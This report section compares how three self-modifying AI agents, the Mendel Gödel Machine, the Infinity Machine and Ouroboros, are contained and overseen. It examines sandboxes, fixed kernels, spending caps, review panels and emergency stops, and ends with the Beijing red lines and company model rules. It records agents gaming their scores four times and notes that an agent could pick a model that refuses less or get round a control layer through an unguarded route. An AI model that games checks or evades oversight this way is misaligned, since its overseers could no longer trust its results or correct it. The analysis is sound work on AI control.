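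The Infinity Machine searches for solutions to research problems and can propose changes to its own prompts and tools. Ganesan designed it for one person with a laptop and a cloud account (*Infinity Machine*, 2026). Ouroboros is an agent that repairs and extends its own harness while it works. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's longest-running public copy, Hope, had been dealing with people by chat, voice, email and social media for 161 days by August 2026.

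| Question | Mendel Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it edit? | The coding agent's source code | Prompts, tools, skills, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing edits | Prompts, tools, memory and core code, depending on the owner's settings |
| What can it never edit? | The host's files | Scoring code, hidden tests, spending controls and the archive of versions | The program that starts and stops it, and its spending limit |
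| Which resources can it reach? | Processors, a code repository and a model server | Files and processors in a sandbox, and model calls within a budget; usually no network | Model calls within a budget, and message and email accounts; in some older tests, the operator's home folder |
| Who approves a change? | Software, if the new version is valid | Software, or a person if the score rises by more than 0.3 | A panel of language models, under rules the owner selects |
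| Can someone undo it? | Yes, older versions stay in the archive | Yes, every version can be restored | Yes, earlier reviewed versions can be restored |

The last row covers only changes to the agent itself. Restoring an old version of Hope would not unsend the emails that a faulty version had sent.

### Isolation in the Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files. The container software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on what the agent writes into its own code. But the agent can still read any file the host shares with the container, including saved passwords if they are in a shared folder.

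The isolation was also incomplete, because the containers used the host's network address to reach a language model on an outside server. A connection to one server is much safer than open internet access, but an agent could still try to exploit a flaw in that server. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the isolation held or do a dedicated safety audit of the agents that evolved inside it.

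They also warn against moving such an agent out of its containers without a new safety review. With access to production systems, outside services or writable storage, it could make unintended changes that spread and are hard to reverse. This is a problem for the laptop owner, who wants the agent to edit a real project folder. One compromise is to give the agent a copy of the folder and have the owner or a separate program transfer approved changes to the original. In Ouroboros, helper agents similarly write in separate working copies, and the main agent checks which files they changed before it accepts their work.

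### The kernel of the Infinity Machine

Ganesan divides the Infinity Machine into a kernel, which its agents cannot write to, and a "genome", which they may edit. The kernel holds anything that would let an agent change its own grade, and the genome holds what an agent may legitimately want to change. A laptop owner could apply the same rule to permissions by blocking the agent's access to anything that would let it widen its own.

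An edit to the genome takes effect only after it has passed through a gate in the kernel:

1. The kernel checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and leaves its own files identical to the last byte.
2. It tests the old and new versions on three small programming tasks, and on two more that it holds back as a separate check.
3. It rejects the new version if its score falls by more than 0.03 on either set of tasks, or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
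4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the new version waits for a person to review it, because such a large gain may come from cheating.

Ganesan reports only one change that the system derived itself and the gate graded. The system had written four lessons from its earlier work, such as a reminder not to repeat failed searches. With these lessons, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set and stayed at 1.000 on the second, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected them. The cost limit has therefore worked once. All the system's research results came from its original version, so we can infer little from them about how the gate would hold up over dozens of accepted edits.

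No edit can trigger the review of large gains on the present tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the original version already scores 0.927 and 1.000, so no edit can raise either score by more than 0.073. The review threshold would matter only on harder tasks, where the system starts with a lower score.

The spending controls have had more use. Before every model call, the kernel checks how much the run has spent and ends it if the total has reached the cap, normally 4 dollars. Ganesan added this cap after a single run cost 7.15 dollars and pushed a session with a 10-dollar budget to 13.88 dollars. The session budget had stopped new runs from starting but let existing ones continue. The cap has since ended five runs. A run can still exceed the cap by up to the price of one call, because the kernel counts only past spending. To keep the laptop agent strictly within 20 dollars, the software would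 have to refuse any call that could cost more than the amount left.

Agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times. In one case, an agent cut a model's official parameter count from five to one by writing the other four parameters into the code as constants. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden tests or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically.

Code that an agent can't edit may still be wrong. In one experiment, the system chose its own problem, which was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent that set up the task entered the scoring range backwards, so better solutions scored lower. A solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored about 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.36. The kernel's validation missed the mistake, as did an agent that audited the task and an independent check of the result.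 Similarly, if the owner had typed a budget of 200 dollars instead of 20, the kernel would have enforced the 200-dollar limit.

### Ouroboros and its constitution

The owner of an Ouroboros agent chooses one of three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the agent's own code. "Advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows edits to protected files after review. A panel of language models reviews each change. The software computes a fingerprint of the change before and after the review and cancels the change if the fingerprints differ, so the agent cannot swap in different code during the review. Another reviewer examines the whole code base only if the owner selects the more thorough of two review settings.

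The panel reviewed 1,522 of Hope's attempts to edit itself and blocked 63.5% of the recent ones. We can't tell from this rate how many harmful changes got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share Hope's blind spots.

The constitution is a written list of principles that the harness reloads for every task and the reviewers use as their standard. One principle is that the agent must not use its freedom to get around the review. Software blocks ordinary attempts to overwrite the constitution, but whether the agent follows it depends on the model. An agent on a laptop could keep the rule "stay in the project folder" unchanged and still open a file outside that folder.

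In an emergency stop, a supervising program outside the agent reads the operator's "/panic" command before the agent does and ends all of the agent's processes, so the agent cannot ignore the command, whatever it has done to its own code. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown. This is encouraging after 161 days of use, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if it had a strong reason to resist.

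The spending limit is also outside the agent, which can't raise it with its ordinary tools. But the limit protects the owner only if it is low enough. Hope had spent $110,600 on model calls by August, or almost $700 a day. The agent can also choose which company's model it uses, and switching may multiply the cost or give it a model that refuses less. Ouroboros therefore records each switch as an auditable configuration change.

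The failure most relevant to a laptop owner happened in benchmark tests. Earlier versions of the test software gave the agent the operator's own home folder, so when it retried a task, it could leave files on the operator's real desktop, even without malice or special skill. Razzhigaev and colleagues gave later versions separate folders, but they accept that an agreement about which paths to use is not enough for complete isolation, which requires a stronger sandbox.

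### Which protections has anyone tested?

The three systems combine limits that software enforces with others that rely on the judgement of a model. The evidence for them also varies.

| Protection | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Containers with read-only host files (Mendel Gödel Machine) | Container software | Description only |
| Fixed scoring code (Infinity Machine) | Kernel and sandboxes | In use, without a systematic search for attempts to break it |
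| Spending cap (Infinity Machine) | Kernel | Ended five runs |
| Review of large gains (Infinity Machine) | Kernel and a human reviewer | Description only |
| Constitution (Ouroboros) | Software to protect the text; the models to follow it | In use, without a measure of compliance |
| Review by several models (Ouroboros) | Software to require it; the models to judge well | Blocked 63.5% of recent attempts |
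| Emergency stop (Ouroboros) | Supervising program | In use, with no recorded resistance |

Each system's developers supplied the evidence about it, and none of these results comes from an experiment in which outsiders tried to defeat the protection. Simple limits, such as spending caps, have the best support because it is much easier to see whether a cap worked than to establish that a review panel caught every dangerous edit.

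### Making a tool without gaining permission

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, recommend the general rule that, in systems like these, creating a capability must not confer authority. They also recommend least privilege, isolation and permissions that expire after a set time.

On an ordinary laptop, the opposite happens by default. If the agent writes a script that uploads files, the operating system runs the script under the user's account, so the script can read whatever that user can read and send it anywhere. The agent gets a new ability and the permission to use it in one step, without asking for either. To follow the recommendation, the owner would run each new tool in an environment with no access to the network or private files unless the owner grants that access separately.

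This restriction would preserve most of the benefit of new tools. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a coding agent wrote itself two tools for looking up and summarising data in office spreadsheets. It used more tokens on the first task because it had to make the tools, but after five tasks it had saved about 110,000 tokens. The tools needed no new authority because they worked on spreadsheets that the agent already had to read. The exact savings are uncertain because the demonstration was not a controlled experiment and two reports of it give different token counts for the first task.

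The Infinity Machine partly follows the rule. If an agent asks for a tool, a helper writes the tool and its tests, and the kernel reruns those tests before the agent may use it. The tests check whether the tool works, not what it should be allowed to access. The sandbox limits access, so a new tool inside it still cannot read the hidden tests or the operator's credentials.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent combines tools it already has permission to use, because actions that are harmless separately can leak data together. Wei and colleagues list checking such combinations as an open problem, along with withdrawing a permission when something it relied on has changed. They have not tested the rule, but they propose measuring how often attacks succeed, how long it takes to isolate a faulty system, and how much extra work the defence adds to legitimate tasks.

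They also point out that restoring an earlier version reverses only the effects that the recovery system covers. If a robot's faulty code has injured someone, restoring older code does not undo the injury. They therefore want emergency stops and limits on force and speed kept where the robot's software cannot edit them. On a laptop, the same reasoning applies to payments, sent messages and deleted files that have no backup.

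### A fixed layer for everything that leaves the agent

A more ambitious proposal would put one fixed layer of software between a self-modifying agent and the outside world. Every file operation, network request and model update would pass through this layer, and the agent could not rewrite it. An inspector could tell if anyone had altered the layer's code or logs. A responsible person would sign a readable description of each change to the agent's model, logic or rules. For high-risk changes, two checkers built in different ways would both have to agree.

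An effect ceiling needs a single place where software can compare each action with the user's grant, and the layer would provide it. The Infinity Machine comes closest to having such a layer. Its agents work in sandboxes that normally have no network access, and in the published work, the operator personally carried out every outside step, such as posting results. But when the system chooses its own research problem, two of its stages need the internet. The layer would then have to check each request, because simply switching the network on or off cannot distinguish a search for a paper from a request that carries a stolen password.

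In Ouroboros, the supervising program controls stopping and a separate limit caps spending, but no single layer checked every file operation in the benchmark tests that exposed the operator's desktop. A layer that covers nine of ten routes may give the owner false confidence, because an agent needs only one unguarded route.

Signing every change would soon lead to approval fatigue. Hope made 1,085 changes to its own code in 161 days, almost seven a day, in a code base of about 176,000 lines. It would be more practical to require a signature only for changes that affect the agent's permissions, model or outside connections, and to let the fixed layer contain the rest.

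A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If each checker misses one harmful change in ten and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 100. If they always miss the same changes, together they still miss one in ten.

The owner must be able to update the layer, even though the agent must not. Ganesan repeatedly had to repair the kernel of the Infinity Machine, for example after two sessions that started in the same second had shared one folder, and an owner who could never update the layer would be stuck with every such mistake. But whoever can update the layer can also weaken it, so the agent must have no access to the update process or the owner's signing key. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent harm, because a private file may have left the machine before anyone reads the log. The proposal is an untested sketch. Its strongest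 part is keeping the controls outside the code that changes, which the three working systems already do to some degree.

### The red lines from Beijing

Some rules for self-modifying AI come from scientists and companies rather than from the design of a particular system. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents a list of limits as a way for countries to coordinate. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

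One of these limits rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", as worded in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*. Another forbids AI systems from taking actions that unduly increase their power and influence.

It is unclear how the first limit applies to today's agents. A person starts the Mendel Gödel Machine and approves the loop as a whole, but nobody approves the individual edits. People can suggest changes to Hope, but the agent decides which ones to pursue and can start one without a human prompt. The laptop owner has explicitly allowed the agent to rewrite its harness, which looks like approval, but the owner does not help write the edits. If the limit requires a person to approve and help with each change, all three cases violate it. If one decision at the start is enough, an agent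 could make hundreds of edits that its owner never imagined.

The second limit depends on the word "unduly". Using a graphics processor the owner has offered is fine, but people may disagree about an idle one that nobody mentioned. An effect ceiling settles this for a single machine, because the owner lists in advance what the agent may use.

The statement's signatories cannot enforce it, since they have no power to bind a company or a government. It came with suggested measures, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials responded to it with enthusiasm. To keep developers from crossing the lines, participants at a September 2024 meeting in Venice proposed agreements under which national safety authorities would commit to registering models (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). IDAIS's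 *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers of the most advanced systems should have to show these authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

Even if governments adopted all of this, it might not apply to Ouroboros running on a user's laptop. The duty of proof would fall on companies that develop the most advanced AI. Ouroboros is free software that anyone can download and connect to an existing model, and a person who does so is not that kind of developer.

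### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that train language models also publish rules for the models' behaviour. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways and not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. It also asks Claude not to influence the training, values or instructions of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

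The words "would prohibit if asked" are useful for a self-modifying agent because an owner cannot foresee every edit. Suppose the agent is about to delete a slow folder check that no instruction mentions. Claude would have to consider whether the owner would object, and the owner fairly obviously would. But Claude is still estimating what the owner wants, and it may be wrong in less obvious cases.

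OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, is more specific about resources. An assistant must not adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. This would rule out collecting passwords for later use. The rule is less clear about an agent that borrows an idle graphics processor to finish the user's task faster, since the goal is then the user's. That case falls under a different rule, which says that on longer tasks the assistant should stay within an agreed scope, including the side effects the user accepts. The Model Spec also gives no authority by default to instructions an assistant finds in a file or a web page.

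Each company trains its models to follow its published rules, which makes the behaviour they describe more likely but does not guarantee it. Later changes to an agent can weaken the training's effect even if the weights stay the same, as happened when OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B learned skills from praise.

Such rules can also stop applying when a self-modifying agent changes models. If the laptop agent runs on Claude and edits its harness to use a cheaper model from another company, the new model has not had the training that Anthropic's constitution describes, but the owner's files, passwords and remaining budget are the same as before. A file permission set in the operating system, or a spending limit at the model provider's end, still applies to the new model as long as the agent can't change that setting or open another account.
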